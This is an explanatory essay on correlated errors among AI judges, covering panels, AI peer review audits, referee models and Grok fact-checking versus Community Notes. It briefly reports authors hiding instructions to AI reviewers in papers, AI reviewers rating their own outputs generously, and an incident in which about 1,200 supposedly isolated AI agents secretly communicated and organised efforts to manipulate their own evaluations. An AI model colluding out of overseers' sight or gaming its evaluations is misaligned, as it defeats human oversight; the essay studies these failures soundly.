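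Nobody has established why models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. One possible cause is that developers train them on overlapping text and increasingly with similar methods. Goel and colleagues found the trend stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Errors in the tests may also contribute. As models improve, more of their apparent mistakes are on questions whose official answers are wrong, and good models will agree on those because they give the correct answer. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty is not the main explanation.

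This trend is a problem for using very capable AIs to check each other. Weaker checkers have a different problem. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. These judges accepted mistakes that they shared, so they overrated models less accurate than themselves. They also marked correct answers as wrong whenever they had got the question wrong, so they underrated more accurate models. If an AI becomes better than all its judges, they will mark some of its correct answers as errors.

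Shared judgements also matter when different institutions use the models. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same kind of job, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of the applicants rejected everywhere may have been unsuitable, so their rejections were not necessarily mistakes. But an applicant whom one model misjudges has far fewer real second chances than there are other firms to apply to.

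### A different kind of judge

Most of these judges are language models that work in much the same way. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether a different kind of judge, the *decision model*, makes different mistakes. Decision models give a probability to each permitted answer, such as each mark from 1 to 5, instead of writing text, and they are much cheaper and faster than ordinary language models. The researchers had two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, and three recent language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek mark essays, chatbot replies, chemistry answers and other work that people had already marked.

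Rao and Callison-Burch picked 84 cases from the graded tasks in which Jev was wrong but most confident. The three language models judged each case, and 96.0% of their 252 verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer. Independent errors would have produced about 50%, even allowing for each model's general tendency to mark too high or too low. For the Decider, the figure was 86.5%, against an expected 48%.

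Some of these "errors" are debatable. Where several people's marks were available for Jev's confident errors, those people had disagreed with each other in most cases. The Decider is also less independent than its design suggests. Its makers built it from Alibaba's language model Qwen, and their training code uses an OpenAI model to label some of the examples.

The overlap in errors limits what escalation can achieve, where a cheap decision model handles the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a language model. Rao and Callison-Burch found that such a system often matched the best language model for less than half the cost. But it never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when they chose the confidence threshold with hindsight. Escalation cannot correct the decision model's confident errors because those cases are never sent on, and the language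 model would have repeated most of those errors anyway. Voting among the judges did not reliably beat the best one either.

Essays by English learners were an exception. The Decider gave the same mark as the human raters on up to 51.0% of items, about as often as the raters matched one another, while the best of the three language models did so on 29.8%. Rao and Callison-Burch cannot explain the result. It suggests that a model can avoid mistakes that the others share, although in this case the Decider would have done best judging alone.

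### Finding mistakes that two models share

When two judges disagree, at least one is wrong and somebody can investigate, but nothing draws attention to a mistake they agree on. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calls this *false agreement* and looks for ways to detect it among 15 models that judged whether claims were true.

How often two AI judges accept the same false claim depends on how often each is wrong and how closely their errors are related. If each accepts a share *p* of false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept a given false claim with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). If each judge accepts 20% of false claims, both accept 4% of them when their errors are independent and 9.8% when the correlation is 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the shared errors to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering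 each judge's error rate to 15% reduces them to 6.8%. A more accurate second judge can therefore prevent more shared errors than one whose errors are less correlated with the first judge's.

The experiments fit this arithmetic. Gorbett and colleagues used two kinds of *probes*, which estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Because these figures come from probes, they may not apply exactly to written verdicts.

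Some shared errors can be caught without an answer key by checking whether models contradict themselves. The researchers gave the models pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. For written answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes too often, the check caught between 30% and 78% of false agreements, depending on the subject. It works least well on judges that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones people would most like to use.

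Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to pick out false agreements from the two models' internal activity. Given one false agreement and one correct agreement, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of claim. On new kinds of claim, that fell to between 64% and 66%, where guessing would give 50%. A detector that read only the better model did just as well as the one that read both. A probe trained instead to tell true claims from false ones did better than either detector, at 90% on familiar claims.

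### When panels do beat a single judge

The 2024 paper that made panels popular reached a more favourable conclusion. Verga and colleagues built a panel from three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and compared it with GPT-4, then the usual judge. The judges decided whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with human markers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

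| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets of questions, at about one-seventh of the cost. But GPT-4 was a weak baseline, since on two of the sets each small model beat it individually. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was drawing on its own knowledge when it only had to compare two answers. When they told it not to overthink, its score on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725, which removed most of the panel's lead there.

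The panel did slightly better than its own best member on two sets and slightly worse on the third, which is close to what Kohli found on MNLI. Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers therefore comes from which judge the panel is compared with, because a panel can easily beat a well-known judge without beating the best one available.

The comparison does not explain every result. Verga and colleagues also used the judges to rank chatbots, and the panel's ranking was closer to the public's than any single judge's was. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, used a panel of 21 combinations of model and instructions. The panel had only about 2.6 effective votes, yet it outperformed every one of its members. Even that many effective votes are better than one if the judges are about equally good. The members of Verga's panel had similar scores on the question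 sets where the panel won. On Kohli's SNLI test, one judge scored far higher than the others, and giving every judge an equal vote made the panel do worse than that judge alone.

Panels can also make results fairer without making them much more accurate. On one set of questions, Verga and colleagues found that each model received its most generous mark from itself. The panel's errors varied less between models than any single judge's did. A company choosing between suppliers might value that, since it would not want one supplier's model to decide which supplier is best.

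### What might make the judges more independent

Changing how the judges work is the easiest option. Kohli tried several such changes with the nine models on the MNLI items, and none helped much.

| Change | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 72.0% |
| Reworded instructions | 2.17 | 72.5% |
| Possible labels listed in reverse order | 2.15 | 72.9% |
| More randomness in the answers | 2.17 | 71.8% |
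| Reasoning written out before the answer | 1.94 | 69.2% |

Asking the judges to reason first made their errors more alike, perhaps because they reasoned in the same way. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much either. Errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 in pairs from the same family and 0.39 in pairs from different families, and the most closely correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 independent votes, less than the 2.09 that seven judges with the original average correlation would provide. Family made more difference in *SynthAVE*, where the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so its effect is worth checking for each task.

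Using different technical designs has not solved the problem of models making the same mistakes so far. Goel and colleagues looked at models built on Mamba, an alternative to the architecture behind most language models, and concluded that a different architecture might not be enough. Training models on different data might help more, since shared data is a likely cause of shared mistakes. But this is hard to test because most leading developers do not disclose their training data.

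Choosing judges that make different mistakes looks more promising. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. The best replacements were weaker models, ranked 15th or lower out of 32, that made different mistakes from the rest. These swaps raised the panels' measured diversity by 25–56% and their accuracy by 0.1–1.1 percentage points. The gain in accuracy is small, and some of it may be luck, because the researchers used the same items to choose the best of thousands of panels and to measure its accuracy. Knight and Leveson had recommended something similar for software. They noted that hardware engineers don't rely on chance to make their designs fail differently, but look for failures the designs share and change the designs to prevent them.

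Giving judges different evidence should help in principle, just as a new medical test adds more than rereading the results of the first. One judge could run code while another reads it, or one could look up a claim while another assesses it from memory. All of Kohli's judges read the same text, so those experiments cannot show how large the benefit would be.

The remaining option is to add a person to the panel. By the formula, a tenth model like the other nine would raise Kohli's panel from 2.18 effective votes to 2.21. A person of similar accuracy whose errors were independent of the models' would raise it to 2.62, more than any number of similar models could. Weighting the votes optimally, so that the nine models could not outvote the person so easily, would raise it to 3.18.

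Real people would probably add less than that. Language models learn from what people write, including their misconceptions, and a person who sees the models' verdicts first may go along with them. Kohli leaves open whether panels of people and models would be more independent in practice. Anyone setting up such a panel can measure its independence on their own task. In Kohli's tests, the estimate of effective votes stabilized after about 200 items with known answers.

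## Scientific peer review by AI

Kohli could count the judges' mistakes because each item had an agreed answer. Scientific journals and conferences also use panels of judges, but often on questions with no agreed answer. Before publishing a paper, they ask several researchers in the field, called referees or reviewers, whether it is correct, original and important. AI now does some of this work. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, the people deciding on 22,977 papers could see an AI-generated review of each one, according to *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026).

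### How peer review divides the work

Each referee writes a critique and usually rates the paper. The authors can reply, and then an editor, known at conferences as an area chair, weighs the reports and decides. If the editor rejects the paper, the authors can submit it to another venue with different referees and a different editor, so nobody has final authority over whether it ever gets published.

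One model could take over much of peer review without anyone changing the rules. Suppose referees use it to draft their reports, the editor uses it to weigh those reports, and the next venue does the same. If the model misjudged a paper, the paper would face the same mistake at every stage. The venues would still be independent institutions, but they would no longer differ much in how they judge papers.

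How well an AI referee can do depends on what it has to judge. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) sort ten common criteria by whether anyone can establish the right answer by the time the decision is due. Only one criterion, whether the paper reports everything it should, gets their top grade. Referees can partly check technical correctness, but some errors are found only years later. Wang and colleagues think there is no reliable answer on originality or importance when the decision is due.

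### Finding errors planted in real papers

The most direct way to test a referee is to put known errors into a paper and see whether the referee finds them. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, using 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They had an AI plant 357 errors in copies of the papers, affecting citations, numbers, mathematics and general consistency. One altered abstract gave the number of dwarf galaxies studied as 140 instead of 14. In another altered paper, a method about 200 times faster cut a 13-hour calculation to 6 minutes instead of the correct 4 minutes.

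Twelve AI reviewing systems then read the papers. The table shows the share of planted errors that eight of the systems found. The "short request" was one sentence asking for a referee report, and the "full instructions" were 978 lines long.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short request | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, full instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short request | 36.7% | 43.9% |
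| Claude Opus 4.7, full instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short request | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |

An editor who asks a leading model for a report might get one that finds most such errors or one that misses nearly nine in ten. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 real conference reviews, found almost none of them, presumably because it had learned what reviews look like but not how to check a paper.

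Zubeldia and colleagues were testing a system they had built themselves, Skepthical. Its lead in astrophysics was no longer statistically significant when they gave GPT-5.5 a third set of instructions, only 471 words long. But it still found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system in the main comparison found more than 26.7%. Skepthical has to download and read the cited papers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had access to the same papers but never fetched one. In machine learning, where the models' recall of the literature seems better, Skepthical had no advantage on citations. This supports the idea that judges gain most from new evidence on subjects they recall poorly.

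Reviewers who look for errors also have an advantage over judges who vote. If only one reviewer notices that 14 has become 140, an editor can confirm the error in seconds, even though the others missed it. In astrophysics, whether Skepthical found a given citation error was almost unrelated to whether Claude Code with full instructions found it (correlation about 0.04). Given their individual success rates, the two together would have found about 60% of those errors, compared with 47% for Skepthical alone. However, the editor would have to deal with both systems' false alarms.

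For most systems, fewer than 10% of objections to the original papers were clearly false. Mathematical objections were false much more often. Among the stronger systems, 30% of these objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

AI judges graded the whole test. For the detection rates, they only had to decide whether a review mentioned an error on a list, so relying on them is a less serious weakness than if they had assessed the papers. The panel of three judges, from different companies, was unanimous 93.5% of the time. One of the researchers also graded every review of one paper without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the panel credited a reviewer with an error that the researcher thought the reviewer had missed, so the true detection rates may be slightly lower. The false-alarm rates are less certain,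 because no such list existed for the original papers, the judges agreed much less often, and nobody compared their verdicts with a person's.

None of these errors came from an author trying to fool the referee. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) also recommends judging AI reviewers by the errors they find, not by how closely they resemble human reviewers, but it reports that AI reviewers often fail against deliberate manipulation. Some authors have already hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. If many venues relied on the same model, a trick that worked at one would probably work at all of them.

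### Judging which research is better

AI does much worse at deciding which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model matched the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November. Two scored near chance, and Wang's report is titled *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*.

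With only 92 pairs, chance can move a score by about ten points either way, so the newer models may be no worse than the older ones. But they show no sign of improvement, even though models became much better at mathematics and programming over the same period. The experts' labels are also opinions, and a model might sometimes be right to disagree with them, but an editor would have no way of knowing when.

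AI reviewers also disagree with one another about quality. Leysen and colleagues had six of them fill in the review form for 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Jev, the decision model that Rao and Callison-Burch had tested as a judge, rated 99% of the papers "weak accept" or better, while Claude Haiku 5.5 rated only 7% that highly. Such differences in generosity would not matter to a venue that accepts a fixed share of papers, but the models also ranked the papers differently, with correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.15 to 0.66. If a venue used only one of these models, its choice of model would determine whether many papers were accepted.

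Leysen and colleagues mainly tested whether papers get lower ratings when their authors disclose AI use, as ICLR now requires. They changed only the disclosure statement in each paper and collected 23,652 reviews from six reviewers. Saying that AI had helped with the writing, the code or the research did not significantly change any reviewer's ratings. Three reviewers gave significantly lower ratings when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, with the authors reviewing each step. All six gave lower ratings when it said that AI had done everything, by between 0.2 and 4.1 points on a ten-point scale.

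Small penalties can change decisions. In a simulated conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers, one of these three reviewers made every decision, and one accepted author at a time disclosed using an agent. The share of accepted papers that were then rejected was 8 to 18 percentage points higher with the disclosure than in a repeat review without it.

The AI reviewers penalised authors for disclosing AI use without inspecting any code or data to see whether anything was wrong. A referee might reasonably trust experiments less if an AI ran them, but authors who expect a penalty will be tempted to disclose less. Leysen and colleagues suggest that venues could collect the disclosure statements without showing them to the AI reviewer. The study used one wording for each level of AI use and ran the language models with little reasoning, so the size of the penalty may differ in other settings.

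### Nine AIs and a rejected paper

In December 2026, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues released a study of what happens when AI also takes over the editor's role. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes one of its cases, a paper that a conference had rejected. Nine AI systems read other AIs' reviews of the paper, and all nine recommended accepting it. When they read the original human reviews instead, most recommended rejecting it.

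The study covered 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences, with reviews by eight models from different families. All nine AI decision-makers disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. A system that escalated cases only when the AI decision-makers disagreed with each other would miss all of these.

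The gap between those two figures is weaker evidence against AI reviews than it looks. The conferences made their decisions after reading the human reviews, so anyone else who read those reviews would be more likely to reach the same decisions. The conference may also have been wrong about the paper that all nine AIs wanted to accept. The study measures agreement with people, and no one has established which papers should have been accepted.

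Two of its other findings are more informative. Together, the eight AI reviews of a paper omitted 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised. Some of those weaknesses may have been trivial or mistaken, but an editor who read only the AI reviews could not have considered them. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to people's ratings, so an editor would have been wrong to take the growing agreement as a sign of accuracy.

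The panel of eight agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. That is a respectable result for such a cheap method, but it falls well short of eight separate opinions, as the low effective number of votes in Kohli's panel would suggest.

### A referee that favours agreement

If a mistaken rejection keeps a correct result from other researchers, it harms them as well as the authors. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models a field in which an AI referee decides which papers count, and readers then ask an AI for the majority view of the papers that passed.

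The papers address a question with two possible answers. A share *s* of them come from authors who adopt the AI's answer, so these papers are either all right or all wrong. The other papers are done carefully, and each reaches the correct answer with probability *q*, independently of every other paper. The AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer, but accepts any other paper only with probability *r*.

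Suppose the AI is wrong, *q* is 0.8, *r* is 0.5, and 200 of 1,000 papers adopt the AI's answer.

- All 200 of those papers are wrong, and the referee accepts them all.
- Of the 800 careful papers, 160 are also wrong, and the referee accepts them too.
- The other 640 careful papers are right, but they contradict the referee, which accepts only 320.

The summary therefore gives the wrong answer, because 360 papers support it and only 320 support the right one. Without the referee, 640 papers would have supported the right answer and 360 the wrong one.

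In general, the right answer wins when (1 − *s*)*qr* is greater than *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*). Rearranging this gives a limit on the share of papers that can adopt the AI's answer before its mistakes take over:

s < 1 − 1/(q(1 + r))

| Chance of accepting a dissenting paper (*r*) | Threshold when *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 1/1.6 = 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 1 − 1/1.2 = 0.167 |
| 0.25 | 1 − 1/1.0 = 0 |

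When the threshold is zero, the referee rejects so many correct papers that right and wrong ones get through in equal numbers, even if every author works carefully and 80% of them are right. A single author who copies the AI is then enough to make the wrong papers outnumber the right ones among those accepted. If *r* is below 0.25, the summary repeats the AI's mistake even when nobody copies the AI.

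Above the threshold, the summary is only as reliable as the AI. If the AI is right on 90% of questions, a summary of thousands of papers is also right on 90%, and everyone who reads it is wrong about the same 10%. Below the threshold, the summary of a large literature is almost always right.

The result depends heavily on *r*, which Kuhle does not measure. The model assumes that the referee is equally likely to accept a dissenting paper whether it is right or wrong. A better referee would often accept correct dissent and seldom accept mistaken dissent. Only its treatment of correct dissent affects the threshold, because whenever the AI is wrong, every paper that contradicts it is right. A referee that can recognise good evidence against its own opinion would therefore cause little of the damage the model predicts. Lean's kernel is the extreme case, since it checks a proof without having any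 opinion about the theorem. But the judges in Kim and colleagues' study rejected correct answers that differed from their own, so *r* is a concern where no check as strict as Lean's is available.

The model also overstates the reliability of human researchers, because it assumes that careful authors make independent mistakes. In practice, a whole field can share the same mistake even when no one uses AI.

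Kuhle proposes letting the summary draw on a preprint server, a website where researchers post papers without peer review. This has the same effect as raising *r* to 1, so the threshold returns to 0.375. Referees would still tell human readers which papers someone had checked. The remedy fails if too many of the preprints copy the AI, and servers have begun to restrict what they accept. In October 2025, after a surge of AI-generated submissions, the server most computer scientists use stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, which brings the filter back in Kuhle's model.

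### What agreement between reviewers cannot reveal

Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove that a venue cannot use agreement among its AI referees to work out how many good papers they reject, however many referees it has, unless it makes assumptions about their errors that the verdicts cannot confirm. Referees who make the same mistakes can produce the same pattern of votes as referees who are correct.

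Chang and Zhang give the example of a venue with 1,000 submissions. Three AI reviewers put forward 200 papers, and human experts read those and accept 120. The venue now knows that 60% of the AIs' choices were acceptable, but it knows almost nothing about the 800 papers that no expert read. If none of those 800 was acceptable, the AIs found every acceptable paper. If all of them were, the AIs found only 120 out of 920, or 13%.

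Records of which AI put forward which paper narrow this range. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer did not choose, the first reviewer alone found 30, the second alone found 30, and both found 6. The first reviewer therefore found 6 of the second reviewer's 36, or one in six. If it finds one in six acceptable papers generally, the 36 it found imply a total of 216. The two reviewers found 66 of those between them, so they would have missed 150.

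Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many turn up in the next. The method assumes that the two catches are independent. AI reviewers tend to find the same papers, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of missed papers too low. The estimate of 150 is therefore a minimum, and the AIs found at most 44% of the acceptable papers. If the reviewers specialised in different subjects, they would overlap less and the estimate could be too high.

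Without such assumptions, the only way to find out how many acceptable papers the AIs missed is to have experts read some of the papers they passed over. A random sample of 192 of the 800 would estimate the number to within about 50, with 95% confidence. The sample does not need to grow if the venue adds more AI reviewers. A fourth AI like the other three would find at most 30 more acceptable papers and would provide much less information than the sample about those still missing.

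A sample like this could also supply the number that Kuhle's model lacks. If experts read a random selection of the papers an AI referee rejected for contradicting accepted results, the venue could estimate how often the referee rejects sound papers that dissent. But the experts might share the AI's mistake, and then the sample would miss it too.

### Whether human referees do any better

Defenders of AI review can point out that human review is also unreliable. In a 2021 experiment at the NeurIPS conference, which Leysen and colleagues cite, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

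Human referees also respond to reputation. Kuhle cites an experiment in which 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it carried only a Nobel laureate's name, 48% when it was anonymous, and 65% when it carried only a junior co-author's name. AI reviewers are not clearly better, since several studies have found that they favour authors from prestigious institutions, though others have not.

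This defence works against critics who compare AI with an ideal referee. Zubeldia and colleagues did not ask human referees to look for the planted errors, and tired volunteers might well have found fewer than the best AI did. The defence is a weaker argument for relying on one model, because when human committees disagree this much, a good paper rejected by one has a real chance at the next. When Leysen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for a rating alone, it gave the same paper a different rating only 6% of the time. Consistency is fairer to authors who submit similar papers, but a paper the model has misjudged will probably get the same rating at every venue that uses that model.

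The other defence is that there are too few referees. Kuhle's model shows why this matters. Suppose a reader gains 1 point from using a correct result and loses 2 from using a wrong one. If checking a paper takes effort worth 0.2 points, readers do best to check authors who are right between 20% and 90% of the time, ignore those below that range and trust those above it. As AI makes papers easier to write, more of them compete for the same attention. If this raises the effort of checking to 0.5 points, readers check only authors between 50% and 75%. If the effort reaches two-thirds of a point or more, they check nobody and rely only on authors' reputations.

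AI can reverse this if it reduces the time and money needed to check papers faster than it reduces what is needed to write them. Skepthical took about 24 minutes and $2.41 per paper. That is a strong reason to use AI to look for errors, which people can then confirm, but a much weaker reason to let it decide what is important, because there is little evidence that it can judge importance well and no quick way to confirm its verdict.

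### Separating criticism from the power to decide

Wang and colleagues propose that nobody who criticises a paper should also decide how much that criticism counts. For some reviews, an AI would write a critique without a score, and people would assess the critique and rate the paper. For others, people would write the critiques, and an AI would work out what rating each critique supports and flag any claims that seemed superficial, inaccurate or misguided. An editor would see everything and make the decision, without being bound by the AI's ratings.

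The test used a single paper, which ICLR had rejected in 2025 after its referees rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. In the half of the test that used human critiques, ChatGPT 5.1 read what the referees had written, without seeing their ratings, and inferred ratings of 6, 8, 6 and 8. The critique from the referee who gave a 3 apparently fit a 6 better, and ChatGPT flagged it as superficial, inaccurate and misguided. An editor would want to know this before rejecting the paper because of the 3. But ChatGPT may simply be more generous than the referees, since it also inferred an 8 where another referee had given a 6, and it never inferred a rating lower than the actual one.

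In the other half, four people read a critique by ChatGPT and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. They all found this easier than an ordinary review. Two of them never opened the paper, so they could not have noticed anything the AI had left out. The four ratings were probably close because everyone had read the same critique.

When ChatGPT assessed its own critique, it gave the paper an 8 and flagged nothing, although it had found faults in all four human critiques. This fits the argument for separating the roles, but one paper and one model are too few to show how often this happens. The experienced area chair who took part rejected the paper, as ICLR had, and found the decision neither easier nor harder. The trial showed that people can carry out the procedure, but not whether it leads to better decisions.

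### Keeping AI reviewers apart

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, considers journals in which AI agents both write and review the papers. Törnberg recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. Reviewers should record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's, and the journal should record which model wrote each review.

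The evidence for having AI reviewers record their verdicts before seeing other reviews is fairly good. In the study by Wei and colleagues, models that read one another's reviews agreed more without becoming more accurate by human standards. But this rule needs technical enforcement. Törnberg describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 AI agents were supposed to work in isolation during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. They found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations.

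Kohli's panel showed that using different model families helps less than one might hope. The eight models in Wei's study came from eight families and still overlooked at least a third of the human reviewers' points. In the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues, two systems found very different errors even though both used Claude, one of them alongside other models. One system had to read the cited papers, while the other wrote programs to check the numbers. A journal might therefore gain more by giving its AI reviewers different tasks and tools than by using models from different companies.

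Choosing different operators is also meant to stop any one of them from controlling what gets published. This only partly works if the operators all rent their models from the same few companies, because a change to one model could then alter the verdicts of many reviewers at once. A journal that kept a record of the models could at least notice when that had happened.

Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents that follows several of these rules, but reports no results from it. Törnberg instead proposes experiments in which matched groups of agents work under different rules, in some cases on manuscripts with known errors. Zubeldia and colleagues have published the errors they planted and records of how each reviewer did, so researchers could first test whether reviewers who work separately find more of those errors than reviewers who confer.

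## Fact-checking on X: one AI's answer compared with Community Notes

Someone who sees a surprising post on the social network X wants to know at once whether to believe it. They can reply "@grok is this true?", and X's AI chatbot, Grok, answers on its own in the same thread. They can also wait for a Community Note, a short correction that X displays under the post if enough volunteers find it helpful, including people who usually disagree with each other.

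### How Community Notes decides what to display

Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers rate each one as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the model at the centre of the system. It predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

- μ is a baseline shared by all ratings.
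- i_u, the rater term, is higher for people who tend to rate notes generously.
- i_n, the note term, is how helpful the note seems once the model has allowed for everything else.
- f_u × f_n is the viewpoint match. It is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way, and negative when they lean opposite ways.

Every hour, a computer finds the values that best fit about 1.5 million people's ratings of about 3 million notes. It infers viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without any labels for left or right. According to Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), the results closely match political leaning. X displays a note only if its note term is at least 0.40, its viewpoint number lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets some further conditions.

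Suppose 48 people rate the same two notes. Thirty-six have a viewpoint of +1 and twelve have a viewpoint of −1. For everyone, the baseline and rater term add up to 0.2. Each note gets 36 "helpful" ratings and 12 "not helpful" ones.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the 36 people at +1 | 27 | 36 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the 12 people at −1 | 9 | 0 |
| Share of all ratings that are "helpful" | 75% | 75% |
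| Note's viewpoint number | 0 | 0.5 |
| Note term | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Note term after the penalty for few ratings | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Does X display it? | Yes | No |

Viewpoint explains much of the support for note B. The model predicts 0.2 + 0.30 + 0.5 = 1 for people on one side and 0.2 + 0.30 − 0.5 = 0 for people on the other, which is how they voted. Viewpoint explains none of the support for note A, so the model credits that support to the note itself. A majority vote would have treated the two notes alike.

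This rule is a practical way to look for independent judges. People who usually disagree are less likely to share a political blind spot, so their agreement is better evidence than the same number of votes from one side. But if both sides make the same mistake, the model counts it as consensus.

The penalty in the table pulls the note term towards zero, about as strongly as nine extra ratings with no support for the note would. It protects against a handful of early or coordinated votes, but it makes the system slow. By Laprevotte's formula, a note's ratings must average 0.44 higher than the rest of the model predicts if it has 100 ratings, and 0.76 higher if it has ten. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that met the model's other conditions and found that 34% had good enough ratings but too few of them. Even a mildly favourable rating can push a note back below the threshold for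 display. X displays about 9% of proposed notes.

Some of that delay seems avoidable. Laprevotte proposes displaying a note once it has stronger support, on eight measures, than several notes that X has already displayed. On past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes, which people rated about as highly as the notes that only X's own rule displayed.

Raters do not always decide independently. Columbia Journalism Review reports that after X displayed a note under a post by an account called Shadow of Ezra, the account asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down. About a day later, the note had lost its "helpful" status. Laprevotte cites simulations in which coordinated groups making up 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes.

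### How often Grok agrees with fact-checkers

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied fact-check requests that X users sent between February and September 2025 to Grok and to Perplexity, another AI service that replies on X. The paper's figures have changed between versions. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, give the figures from the latest version, dated September 2026, which covers 1,555,275 requests in English. On 188 posts that three professional fact-checkers had also rated, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

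The February 2026 version was less favourable to Grok. It used only 100 posts, on which Grok agreed with fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The newer figure is for Grok-3 specifically, so the two versions may not have tested the same model.

In the latest figures, Grok agrees with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker does. The 58% agreement rate doesn't measure how often Grok is right or show that it is as good as a professional. Professionals disagree with each other on four posts in ten, so even a perfect judge would score low on agreement with them. The rate also hides how serious the mistakes are. A fact-checker who calls a post "misleading" instead of "false" and a chatbot that labels a fake video as real may each count as one disagreement.

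Grok has given different answers to the same question. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) collected its answers to repeated questions about one AI-generated video of a bombed airport. In 31% of the answers, Grok said that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv airport. When a single judge is this inconsistent, the verdict each user gets depends partly on luck, and most users ask only once.

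Users often cannot check how Grok reached its answer, whereas a Community Note has to include a source. In Wack and Warren's sample from early 2026, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

### Who asks which AI, and whether it changes their minds

People who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true of Perplexity. Both groups ask more often about posts by Republicans, which both AIs are also more likely to rate as inaccurate. So Grok's ratings do not simply match its main users' politics.

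Having two AIs on the platform is less useful if each side consults only its own. In the February version of the paper, Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated, and on 13.6% one called the claim true and the other called it false. Someone who asked only one AI about a post in that 13.6% would get a confident answer and miss the disagreement that shows the post needs a closer look.

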